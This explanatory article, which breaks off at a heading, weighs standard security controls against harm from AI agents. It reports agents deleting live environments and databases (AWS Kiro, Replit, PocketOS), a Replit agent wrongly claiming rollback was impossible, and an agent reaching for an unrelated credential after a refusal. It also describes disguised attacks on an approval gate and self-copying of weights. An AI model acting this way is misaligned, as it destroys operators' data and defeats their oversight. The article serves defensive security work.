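# Which standard security controls limit harm from a misbehaving AI model

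## Five standard controls and what each one trusts

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files or call services as well as write text. A company might give an agent access to its code repository and ask it to fix a bug, or give it access to a mailbox and a calendar and ask it to arrange a meeting. The model chooses the steps, and ordinary software carries them out. When the model produces a request to delete a file, a program outside the model receives the request and either deletes the file or refuses.

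Organisations that run agents already have many security controls, meaning technical or organisational measures that prevent, limit or reveal harm to a system. They built these to guard against thieves, careless staff and dishonest insiders. A misbehaving model, meaning one that does something its operator did not want, has something in common with all three. It may make a mistake, follow instructions that an outsider planted in a document it was reading, or pursue a goal of its own. Many controls work the same way whatever the cause, because they respond only to what the model does. Others depend on the model's cooperation or on somebody's good judgement, so the cause matters a good deal for them.

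### Three kinds of harm

Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy a shared folder of sales records and write a summary for the finance director. The agent has permission only to read and edit files in that folder. If it gets into the payroll database, that is an unauthorised action, meaning one beyond its permissions. If it deletes last year's records because it mistook them for duplicates, that is a harmful authorised action, one that its permissions allow but the operator would not have wanted. If the summary overstates revenue tenfold and the director orders stock based on it, the damage comes from harmful output, which is text, analysis or code that does damage when a person or program relies on it.

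An instruction such as "do not delete anything" does not change an agent's permissions, because no software enforces it. If an agent with delete rights ignores the instruction, the deletion is a harmful authorised action. A software flaw does not change permissions either, so an agent that exploits one is acting without authorisation, even though the system did not block it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) uses "unauthorized" more broadly, for any release, change or blocking of information against the wishes of the person who controls it. That definition also covers the deleted sales records. The narrower sense is more useful for judging controls, because a computer can enforce permissions but has no access to that person's wishes.

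### The five controls

The standard American reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials also use it when they approve systems for operation. It sorts controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, and SC for system and communications protection. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control.

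Least privilege (AC-6) means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. The entry covers users and processes acting on their behalf, so it already includes AI agents. One enhancement, AC-6(8), concerns software that runs with higher privileges than the person using it, because that person may gain those privileges indirectly. An example is an agent that holds an administrator's credentials and takes requests from junior staff. Another enhancement, AC-6(10), prevents ordinary users from performing privileged functions, including disabling or altering security controls.

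Separation of duties (AC-5) divides a sensitive process into roles so that no single party can complete it. NIST's example is that staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions, because they could grant themselves access and then erase the evidence. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", so the control does not stop two parties who work together. The entry refers to the duties of "individuals", which leaves it unclear whether two AI agents count as two parties.

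An audit log records who did what and when, and is kept where the actor cannot change it. It does not stop an action as it happens. The AU family of controls, AU-1 to AU-16, covers which events to log, who reviews the records and how long to keep them. AU-9 covers protecting the log, with enhancements that include write-once hardware, storage on a physically separate system and dual authorisation. In the access-control family, AC-6(9) requires logging every use of a privileged function, because authorised users misuse these functions both deliberately and by accident.

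A sandbox is an isolated computing environment with restricted access to networks, files and other programs. Two entries cover most of the idea. SC-7, Boundary Protection, covers traffic in and out and includes an enhancement titled "Deny by Default — Allow by Exception". SC-39, Process Isolation, keeps running programs separate from one another. The usual technique, described in AC-6(4), is a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), where a user can have broad privileges inside the machine but only limited privileges over other virtual machines and the physical computer. This suits an agent, which can install software, break things and start again without affecting anything the operator cares about. An older term for part of this, from Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, is "confinement", which means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release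 them.

The two-person rule requires two authorised parties to approve the same act. NIST calls it dual authorization and lists it as AC-3(2), an enhancement of access enforcement. It is easily confused with separation of duties, which gives different steps to different parties, such as writing a payment order and releasing the money. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and warns organisations to consider emergencies, when waiting for a second approval could endanger people.

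Much of the catalogue consists of templates with blanks. AC-3(2) requires two approvals for commands or actions that the organisation must name, and any action it doesn't name can go ahead with one approval or none. Sometimes another body fills in the blanks. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, a version of these entries for cloud services that US agencies use, fills one blank in AC-6 with "all security functions". The catalogue also changes, though slowly. NIST issued a minor release in August 2025, and its list of new and revised controls includes none of the five.

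### Trusted components and the reference monitor

Every security control relies on trusted components, which are parts whose failure or dishonesty would defeat the control. A component is trusted if the control relies on it, whether or not it has been shown to be reliable. The locksmith who installs a lock is trusted in this sense even if he is dishonest. Much of security design consists of making the trusted components few and simple enough to check.

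*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the classic account of how to restrict what programs can access. It addressed a US Air Force problem. The Air Force wanted single computers to serve people with different security clearances at the same time, but its existing defence was a barrier around the machine, with everyone inside cleared to the highest level of information it held. The study pointed out that this defence fails on a shared machine, because a malicious user may have legitimate access and be able to run his own programs. Whatever controls the execution of programs therefore had to provide the defence, by limiting each program to the references that an outside authority had approved for the user it was serving. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, because it is inside the barrier, has valid credentials and can write code.

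Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Under this concept, a mechanism checks every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of permitted types of access. One can draw the list as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the permitted operations in the cells. In the sales example the agent's row says "read, write" under the sales folder and nothing under payroll. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

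1. Every access must go through it, with no exceptions.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson gave the last of these the same weight as the others, because there is no basis for calling the system secure if nobody can show that the mechanism works in all cases.

He checked a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against the requirements. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a rudimentary reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, which broke the rule against exceptions. Even if the operating system counted as the checking mechanism, it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Several teams had also already broken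 into it, so it failed the requirement to resist tampering.

Anderson stated the general rule that follows from this case: any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same protection and scrutiny as the rest of it. The rule also covers programs that act for AI agents. Developers often place a helper service between an agent and a database, and give the helper broad credentials so that it can serve many requests. If the helper carries out every request the agent sends, the restrictions on the agent's own account offer little protection, and the helper has become a trusted component even if nobody planned it.

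The size requirement also bears on the popular proposal to have one AI model vet another's actions. The reviewing model may catch a great deal, but a terabyte of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) holds about 500 billion values at two bytes each, and nobody can analyse those the way Anderson had in mind. Testing can't replace that analysis, because, as Anderson said, when teams hired to break into a computer fail, all one learns is that the system's security is unknown. A reviewing model is therefore the hardest kind of trusted component to check, and it makes sense to put a simpler mechanism behind it.

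Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor depends on the system correctly identifying every user at all times, on sound physical security and communications, and on working hardware. The assumption about identity is unreliable for agents. An agent that runs under an employee's login gets all of that employee's permissions, including access to payroll, and the audit log records its actions under the employee's name.

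Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, several of which restate Anderson's requirements as working advice. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small, because normal use does not exercise improper access paths and so does not reveal mistakes in them. Least privilege appears under its present name, justified as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, without reference to malice. "Separation of privilege" requires two keys instead of one, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Separation of duties and the two-person rule both derive from this principle.

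The principle of "fail-safe defaults", which deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of agents, is to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. If the list leaves out something legitimate, the system refuses it, someone complains, and the operator fixes the list. If the operator lists forbidden acts instead, the system allows any harmful act missing from the list, and people may not notice. This seems even worse with a capable agent, because whoever writes the list has to foresee everything the agent might try.

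Saltzer and Schroeder also warned about permissions that change. To find out whether a user can read file X, one must check their current access to X, then whether they can change who has access, then whether they can change who may make that change, and so on up. An agent that administers accounts or edits configuration files needs the same check, because its real permissions include everything it could grant itself.

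They were less confident in logs. "Compromise recording" is the idea that a reliable record of a breach can stand in for preventing it. For example, if someone breaks into a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, the damage shows that they have been inside. They thought this carries over poorly to computers, because a clever attacker can undo both the logical damage and the record of it. This is why a log should be kept out of the actor's reach. They offered all of these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a design that breaks one may still be sound if someone has carefully examined why.

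### Four questions to ask of any control

A control can limit harm from a misbehaving model only if something outside the model enforces it. The enforcement point is the place where software or a person allows or refuses an action. Written instructions and reluctance instilled by training can make misbehaviour rarer, but they rely on the model itself to enforce them, so they don't limit what happens once it misbehaves.

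*Must the harm pass the enforcement point?* Anderson's rule is that every access must pass it, without exception, and this question applies the same rule to harm. An agent must pass a file permission check to reach payroll data. No such check stops a wrong summary from reaching the director, since delivering the summary was the agent's job. NIST similarly notes that an organisation can directly protect information only while it is inside the system.

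A control may check only whether an action is permitted, or also whether it is right. If the access table permits an agent to delete files, the agent can delete originals as well as duplicates. Telling them apart requires looking at the files and knowing what they are for. An approval step for an agent's riskier actions is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows a person to judge whether the access is needed.

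Some controls depend on a reviewer being honest, competent and independent, and a reviewer can meet one of these demands and fail another. An honest colleague who cannot read the code may approve a bad change, and so may an expert who is rushing through a long queue of requests. Independence is harder to arrange with AI models than with people. If an operator uses two copies of one model as author and reviewer, they may share a blind spot and miss the same error without colluding. NIST suggests rotating the duty to prevent collusion, but this achieves little when every reviewer is a copy of the same model.

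The last two questions involve a tradeoff. A control that checks only whether an action is authorised can use a small mechanism and require trust in few people, but it will let through every harmful action that is authorised. To stop those, the control must also assess the action itself, and whoever or whatever makes that assessment becomes a trusted component. The five controls make this tradeoff to different degrees.

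| Control | What it judges | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Permission only | Whoever set the permissions, and the mechanism that checks them |
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Permission, by role; the party in the next role may also judge the work | Parties that neither collude nor share a fault |
| Audit logging (AU family) | Nothing at the time; a reader judges afterwards | Intact records, and a reader who understands them while there is still time to act |
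| Sandboxing (SC-7, SC-39) | Permission only | The isolating software and hardware, and every service within reach from inside |
| Two-person rule (AC-3(2)) | Permission, and the act itself if the approvers look | Two approvers who understand the request and decide separately |

### A worked example: capping outbound data

A limit on how fast data can leave a computing environment shows how the questions apply to a control that nobody designed with misbehaving models in mind. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic described more than 100 security measures it had adopted under a tier of safeguards called ASL-3. They were meant to stop theft of model weights, mainly by sophisticated non-state attackers, since whoever copies the weights has the model. The measures included two-party authorisation for access to the weights and a preliminary limit on outbound bandwidth from the computing environments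 that held them. Anthropic said in its report that it might later change the measures or turn them off, so they are not a guide to its present policy.

If a model's weights are one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and outbound traffic is capped at 10 megabits a second, sending the weights out takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. On an uncapped line of one gigabit a second, it would take about two and a quarter hours. These round numbers are illustrative, not Anthropic's. The cap slows the theft rather than preventing it, so the transfer has to run undisturbed for more than a week, which gives defenders time to spot it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, compared with the attacker's resources, its "work factor". They complained that nobody can calculate it for many computer protections, but it is easy to calculate for a bandwidth cap.

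The cap does well on the first three of the four questions. It works outside the model, in network equipment. The weights must pass through it, provided that every route out of the environment falls under the same limit; a single forgotten link would invalidate the nine-day estimate. The limit is the same for every sender, so the nine days apply equally to a burglar, a bribed engineer and a model that is trying to copy itself elsewhere. However, the cap depends on trusting whoever has the authority to raise it. It also depends on someone watching the traffic, because the delay doesn't stop a thief if nobody notices the transfer.

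The same agent could also send a harmful message of 200 bytes, a couple of lines of text, which is enough for a password, a command that wipes a database, or a wrong dose. At 10 megabits a second, the message leaves in about a sixth of a millisecond. Tightening the cap hardly helps. At one kilobit a second, ten thousand times slower, sending the weights would take some 250 years, but the message would still get out in 1.6 seconds.

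The message passes through the same enforcement point as the weights, but the cap measures volume, and the harm in a short message lies in its content. For content, Anthropic used automated classifiers that monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. Such a classifier can stop a 200-byte message only if it recognises it, so the classifier is itself a trusted component. A wrong revenue figure in a summary for the finance director would fall well outside any narrow class it was built to catch.

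## Least privilege: the AWS outage of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells an AI coding agent called Kiro, which its own engineers also use. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes to a customer-facing system in mid-December. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and connections the system ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which covers both the newspaper's account and the company's reply, the system was Cost Explorer, where customers track their cloud spending. The outage hit one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

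Employees told the newspaper that this was possible because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers also did not need a second person's approval before making changes, although AWS would normally require it. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention".

The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company. The December outage is better established, because Amazon accepts that it happened and that an AI tool was involved, and disputes only the cause.

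### Amazon's reply

Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on, and this one allowed more than it should have. The company said the same issue "could occur with any developer tool", with or without AI, or with a manual change. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and its users configure which actions it may take. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

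AWS described the effects as very small. One of its hundreds of services went down in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted it about the outage. AWS still added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live system that customers use.

Amazon's argument about access control is sound. If a role can delete a live environment, a faulty script, a tired engineer and an AI agent can all use it to do so, and correcting the role protects against all of them. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked Amazon's reply as blaming the engineer for having permissions he should not have had. That may be a fair criticism of how Amazon treats its staff, but a least-privilege review would have reached a similar conclusion about the engineer's permissions.

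The argument is weaker on how often such incidents happen. An engineer with the same role might hesitate before deleting a live environment to fix a fault, and Amazon's statement gave no figures comparing agents with people. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro and was tracking adoption closely. If agents work under engineers' roles, using them more means more sessions in which an excessive permission can do damage, even if agents are no more careless than people.

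Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer running the agent answers the request, so it pauses the agent without involving a second person. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer had switched the requests off or had approved the deletion.

### How an agent gets its permissions

An administrator grants permissions to a role. When an engineer signs in and takes on that role, the computer issues credentials, a digital proof of identity that accompanies every command. If the engineer starts an agent in the same session, the agent's commands carry the same credentials. The agent therefore has the role's permissions, although nobody decided separately what it should be able to do.

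The service that receives a command acts as Anderson's reference monitor, checking the command against a list of permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, stress that establishing who sent a request (authentication) does not show that the sender may perform the requested action on somebody's behalf (authorisation). According to Amazon, the AWS software carried out both steps correctly, identifying a valid role and applying its list of permissions, but the role had been configured with the wrong permissions.

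If the role had lacked permission to delete, the service would have refused the command whether Kiro had misdiagnosed the fault, followed an instruction planted in a file, or set out to do damage. The main attraction of least privilege for AI agents is that it can block an action without anyone having to establish the model's reasons, which is hard to do even afterwards. A plausible but false justification might persuade a person asked to approve a deletion, but it has no effect on a permission check.

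### The confused deputy

Inheritance solves an older problem, though it looks careless after an outage like this one. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its programs was a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a protected directory that also held the company's billing file, so the operators gave it a licence to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

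Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not indicate which it was using. It was supposed to write statistics on the operators' authority and debugging output on the user's. Hardy considered the obvious fixes, but blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would stop legitimate requests. The rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". A new command let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

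His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

The same problem arises whenever an operator gives an AI agent more access than the people it serves have. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to access the HR database, but the agent is, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it becomes a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues extend the idea to planted instructions. An email in an agent's inbox has no authority, but if the agent obeys an instruction in it, the sender in effect acts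 with the authority of the mailbox's owner.

For the salary request, the remedy is to allow an action only if both parties may perform it:

allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both sets". The arrangement that AWS employees described meets this condition automatically. The agent's permissions were the engineer's permissions, so the agent could do nothing that the engineer could not do himself. Kiro was using borrowed authority, but it had only one source of it, and the confusion that Hardy described needs two. The deletion was possible because the engineer's own permissions were too broad, and the agent received all of them. Preventing that takes a third set:

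allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the task needs

If the task does not require deletion, the service refuses to delete anything, however broad the engineer's role. The formula offers less protection against planted instructions. If the agent follows instructions planted in an email, the service will still allow any action that falls within all three sets.

### Permissions that nobody meant to give

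Two other deletions began with permissions broader than anyone intended. The company Replit has an agent that builds and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using it to make an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses, when the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. The freeze evidently left the agent's access to the live data in place, so it restrained the agent no more than any other written instruction would.

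Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Lemkin recovered the data himself, after the agent had wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. The agent also produced a statement that it had panicked, which is weak evidence of why it acted because it is more text from the same model.

The company responded by separating the development database from the live one. Replit now states in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database. By design, the agent can still affect it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any structural changes made with the agent's help to the live database, and these can include deleted columns and tables. A user who publishes without checking the changes may therefore delete live data.

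The other deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. An agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent then used an access token meant for a limited function but with broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. One command deleted the live database and the backups, which were on the same storage volume. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reported that the founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. Railway has since recovered the data.

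The PocketOS case shows that a refusal blocks only one command, and the agent can go on to try something else. To know what an agent can do, an operator therefore has to count the permissions on the agent's own account and every credential it can reach, including those meant for other purposes.

### A permission table for a repair agent

If a company wants an agent to repair faults in one of its services, the simplest way to apply least privilege is to choose how far down this table the agent may go.

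| The agent may | Harms this rules out | Harms that remain | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | Any change the agent itself could make to the service | Leaks of customer data found in the logs; a wrong diagnosis | Every repair waits for a person |
| Read and restart | Deletion of data or settings | An interruption at a busy hour; repeated restarts | Repairs that need a rebuild |
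| Read, restart and delete | Direct changes to other services | Loss of the service and its data | None within this service |

Kiro had the permissions in the bottom row. With those in the middle row, it could still have interrupted Cost Explorer by restarting it at a bad moment, but it could not have deleted the environment. If a rebuild was the right repair, an engineer would have had to do it. This would have delayed the repair, but the engineer might have noticed that the environment was live.

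The choice is less painful if the agent's permissions can vary by job. Suppose the agent handles 100 faults a month, of which 60 need only a diagnosis, 35 need a restart and five need a rebuild. If the agent always has permission to delete, it has that permission during 95 jobs that don't need it. Suppose also that it wrongly deletes something in one of every thousand jobs in which it can delete. That is 0.1 wrong deletions a month, or one every ten months. If the agent gets the permission only for the five rebuilds, the rate falls to 0.005 a month, or one in nearly 17 years. These numbers are invented, and the true gain is probably smaller, because an agent that is already deleting things during a rebuild seems more likely to delete the wrong one than an agent reading logs.

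Voluntary guidance from an international meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore in May 2026 recommends that agent developers tie permissions to the current task instead of the agent's lasting identity, prohibit some actions altogether, and check access to a tool before the agent uses it. Under the guidance, an agent that needs more access must get explicit authorisation and may not inherit it from broader permissions set at deployment. The organisations that deploy agents have to decide where that authorisation is required.

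Surapani and colleagues also want permission decided each time the agent uses a tool, rather than granted through a broad credential at the start. They reviewed 89 primary sources and count enforcement while the agent is running among the main unsolved problems. Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to determine what each task needs, which in the repair example means recognising the five rebuilds before they begin. That classification has to come from outside the agent, because the company gains very little if the agent can automatically receive permission to delete by declaring that a job is a rebuild.

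### What perfect least privilege leaves

Suppose the company solves all of that. An environment is corrupted, rebuilding it is the right repair, and the agent has permission to delete only that environment for the next hour. The agent may still delete it before copying settings that exist nowhere else, or take the service down on the morning when customers close their books for the month. The permission check correctly allows both actions because the repair requires deletion. These actions are authorised but harmful, and removing the permissions that allow them would also prevent the repair.

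Permissions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses this, because an agent can read an output, change it, pass it on and trigger another process. For example, a repair agent that can edit a settings file and restart a service can put any setting into effect, including one that points the service at an empty database. Checking combinations quickly becomes laborious, since twenty permissions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which an agent uses them. The paper also describes a related gap, where an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for someone else.

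Sometimes the operator can make a permitted action less dangerous. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once, while the same deletion through its website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since applied the 48-hour window to both. An agent with permission to delete can still take a service down, but the service's owner has two days to restore the data. This approach doesn't work for every action, since an operator can't recall confidential data once an outsider has read it.

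AWS introduced peer review after the outage so that somebody would judge whether a particular action is sensible. A colleague who knows the service can question whether to delete an environment, and whether to do it today. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule applies when an agent seeks access.

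## Separation of duties: an experiment with 313 test cases

The peer review that AWS introduced requires a second engineer to check a change before it reaches the live system. Accountants used the same idea long before computers. When a company buys a machine, somebody has to authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A clerk who does all four can pay himself for a machine that never arrived. If four people do them, he needs an accomplice to falsify the delivery record. Separating the tasks also catches honest mistakes, because a payment for ten machines won't match a delivery note for one.

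*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) turned this practice into rules for computers. Most work on computer security at the time dealt with keeping secrets, but a business mainly needs its records to be correct. In the paper's model, users can change protected data only by running approved programs. Each program takes the data from one valid state to another, much as double-entry bookkeeping requires a balancing entry for every change to an account. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and somebody must check that the list separates the duties. Each program also logs enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, and nobody can overwrite the log.

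Clark and Wilson's list is stricter than Anderson's access table, which would show only that a warehouse clerk may write to the stock records. The list would let the clerk change them only through the program that records deliveries. Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a program from running it.

The paper led to a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, but also drew criticism. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions separated duties sensibly but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. They also gave a business example of "dynamic" separation, which applies to each item instead of each person: a manager may write some payment orders and approve others, but may not do both for the same order.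 Dynamic separation suits AI agents because an operator can easily give one agent different roles in different jobs.

### One request, four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026), an independent researcher, tested a version of this for an agent that can run commands and change files on a Windows computer. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that most agents use.) Jing divided the steps between proposing an action and executing it among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. The design is based on imperial Chinese government, in which separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out orders. The system consists of 1,635 lines of code and a file of 17 rules.

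Suppose the repair agent from the previous section wants to run a script that deletes a folder of old logs.

1. The planner drafts the action. It can submit an ordinary command or fill in a form that names the operation, the full location of the folder and any options. The form is easier to check, because a command language offers many ways of writing the same act.
2. The policy gate compares the draft with its rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". If the answer is "ask", an engineer must approve the deletion, and the gate treats silence as a refusal. If she agrees, the gate issues an approval for that script.
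3. The executor, which holds the power to delete, checks that the approval is genuine, unused and matches the script. It then runs the script and records that it has used the approval.
4. The auditor reads the audit log, which Jing calls the ledger, on a schedule. It looks for the ruling, the execution, the receipt and the closing entry, and reports anything unresolved.

The planner can therefore propose a deletion but cannot carry it out, and the executor will not act on a proposal without a ruling. Jing assumed that the adversary is the agent, or someone who has taken control of it, and that the adversary is pursuing a goal rather than being careless.

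### Tying the approval to the file

The approval in step 2 has to identify the exact script, not just describe it. Jing's first version checked only the description of the action, so a script could change between approval and execution while the approval stayed valid. Jing tried seven variations of this on a decoy file, and two deleted the file.

The remedy is a hash, a short value calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file changes the hash. The gate records the script's hash when it decides on the request, and the executor calculates it again just before running the script. After Jing made this change, none of the seven variations ran. In a larger group of 31 cases involving altered files and misused approvals, adding the executor's check raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3 percent) to 28 (90.3 percent).

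The approval must also work only once. If an engineer allows a restart at three in the morning, when nobody is using the service, she has not agreed to another restart at noon. The script and its hash are the same both times, so the second restart would also pass the file check. An earlier version of Jing's system blocked 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval, and making approvals single-use raised this to 100 percent. The executor itself records the use, because if a separate program did so and failed, the approval would remain valid without anyone noticing.

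Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at a similar rule in *L3M*. L3M is a system that researchers at Amazon built for running many agents. An agent may edit a build file, which lists the commands for assembling a program, but a person has to approve the file before it runs. The approval is a hash of what the person read, so any edit cancels it. The hash also covers files that the build file includes and scripts that it calls, because an agent could otherwise change what runs without editing the approved file.

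Even so, a script's hash doesn't cover the data the script will act on. Suppose someone approves a script that deletes everything in a folder, and a colleague then moves the company's accounts into that folder. The hash would be unchanged, so the approval would still be valid and the deletion would be a harmful authorised action. Approving a list of named files is safer, though the list is more tedious to read.

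### What the gate stopped

Jing wrote and finalized 313 test cases before testing any version of the system. Of these, 54 were normal tasks, 74 were openly dangerous operations and 122 were disguised dangerous operations. Another 31 tampered with files or approvals after a ruling. The remaining 32 broke something the system needed, such as its policy file, to see whether it would then refuse to act. It refused in 87.5 percent of them.

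Jing compared eight versions, from direct execution with no checks to the full system inside a sandbox. Five of the disguised operations could not have run on any computer, so the success rates below for disguised attacks use the other 117. Jing bases the main comparison on these versions:

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Normal tasks completed |
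|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gate that checks commands against rules | 43.6% | 31.1% | 100% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 29.7% | 100% |
| All four roles, with the executor's hash check | 30.8% | 29.7% | 100% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 88.9% |

The number of successful attacks fell from 115 to 51 with the simple gate, to 36 with all four roles, and to nine when the sandbox was added. The sandbox accounts for 27 of the 106 attacks stopped, about a quarter, and these should not be credited to separation of duties. The simple gate, which resembles Anderson's reference monitor, accounts for 64. Going from the simple gate to all four roles stopped only 15 more, and because several features changed at that step, it isn't clear which of them helped.

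The figures for openly dangerous operations look odd, since a disguised attack should be harder to stop. Jing counted an answer of "ask" as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request, and this may partly explain the figures. The table therefore shows a sensible worst case, in which no independent person answers the requests. Fewer dangerous operations should go through if a careful engineer answers them.

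The sandbox also wrongly blocked six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 percent. The initial count was 11, but Jing found that five of these only read data and that the real sandbox would have allowed them. The gate refused none of the six. Its rules allowed work in a temporary area that the sandbox did not let the agent change, so a task could be approved and then fail. An operator could probably recover much of the lost work by making the gate and the sandbox allow changes in the same areas.

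### Telling the model to ask first

A simpler approach is to instruct the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and asked each to rule on 150 of the cases five times. Jing could interpret 447 of the answers about dangerous operations, and 349 of these (78.1 percent) permitted the operation. For disguised attacks, the rate was 94.7 percent. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

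The 78.1 percent includes every dangerous operation that a model did not refuse outright, so it doesn't measure how often models ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, so Jing recorded it as permitting every dangerous operation. Yet it asked for approval, as instructed, in 32.7 percent of all its answers, including those about normal tasks. The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that an instruction to ask offers little protection when nobody independent answers. Jing's gate also needs an independent answer, but it can refuse outright under rules that the agent cannot change.

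The models did interfere less with normal work than the gate. On a majority of five runs, Claude Opus 5 failed to execute one of 30 normal tasks, and the other two models executed all of them. These results are only roughly comparable with the gate's 11.1 percent, because the models were tested on fewer cases.

### How much weight the results can bear

Jing's paper is a single-author preprint, submitted to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) but not yet peer reviewed. Jing designed the defence, wrote the attacks and decided what counted as success. Fixing the cases in advance and publishing the raw results help, but an outsider might have thought of attacks that Jing did not. All the tests ran on one computer with one operating system.

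The 7.7 percent comes partly from a behavioural model, a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would do, instead of from running every case. Jing later ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable result, and five of the 66 (7.6 percent) had an effect. The close match offers limited reassurance, because the behavioural model had also predicted five successes among the 94, and none of them were the five that occurred. Of the five actual successes, three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, one had an unclear result, and one deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, so the boundary failed in that case.

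There is better evidence that the sandbox is useful. Jing ran the same 88 attacks with it on and with it off. Turning it off let through 45 attacks that it had blocked, and no attack got through only when it was on. Jing's general conclusion about the sandbox therefore seems more reliable than the exact effect size in the table.

A more serious limitation is that Jing supplied the actions instead of having an agent devise them, so the results don't show how often a real agent would try an attack. They also don't show what it would do after a refusal. The agent at PocketOS looked for another credential when its own caused trouble. If an agent tried ten different disguises and each had an independent 7.7 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.923¹⁰, or about 55 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, and a run of refusals might alert someone.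 But even with a low success rate per attempt, an agent may well succeed eventually if it can keep trying and nobody is watching.

### What the gate trusts

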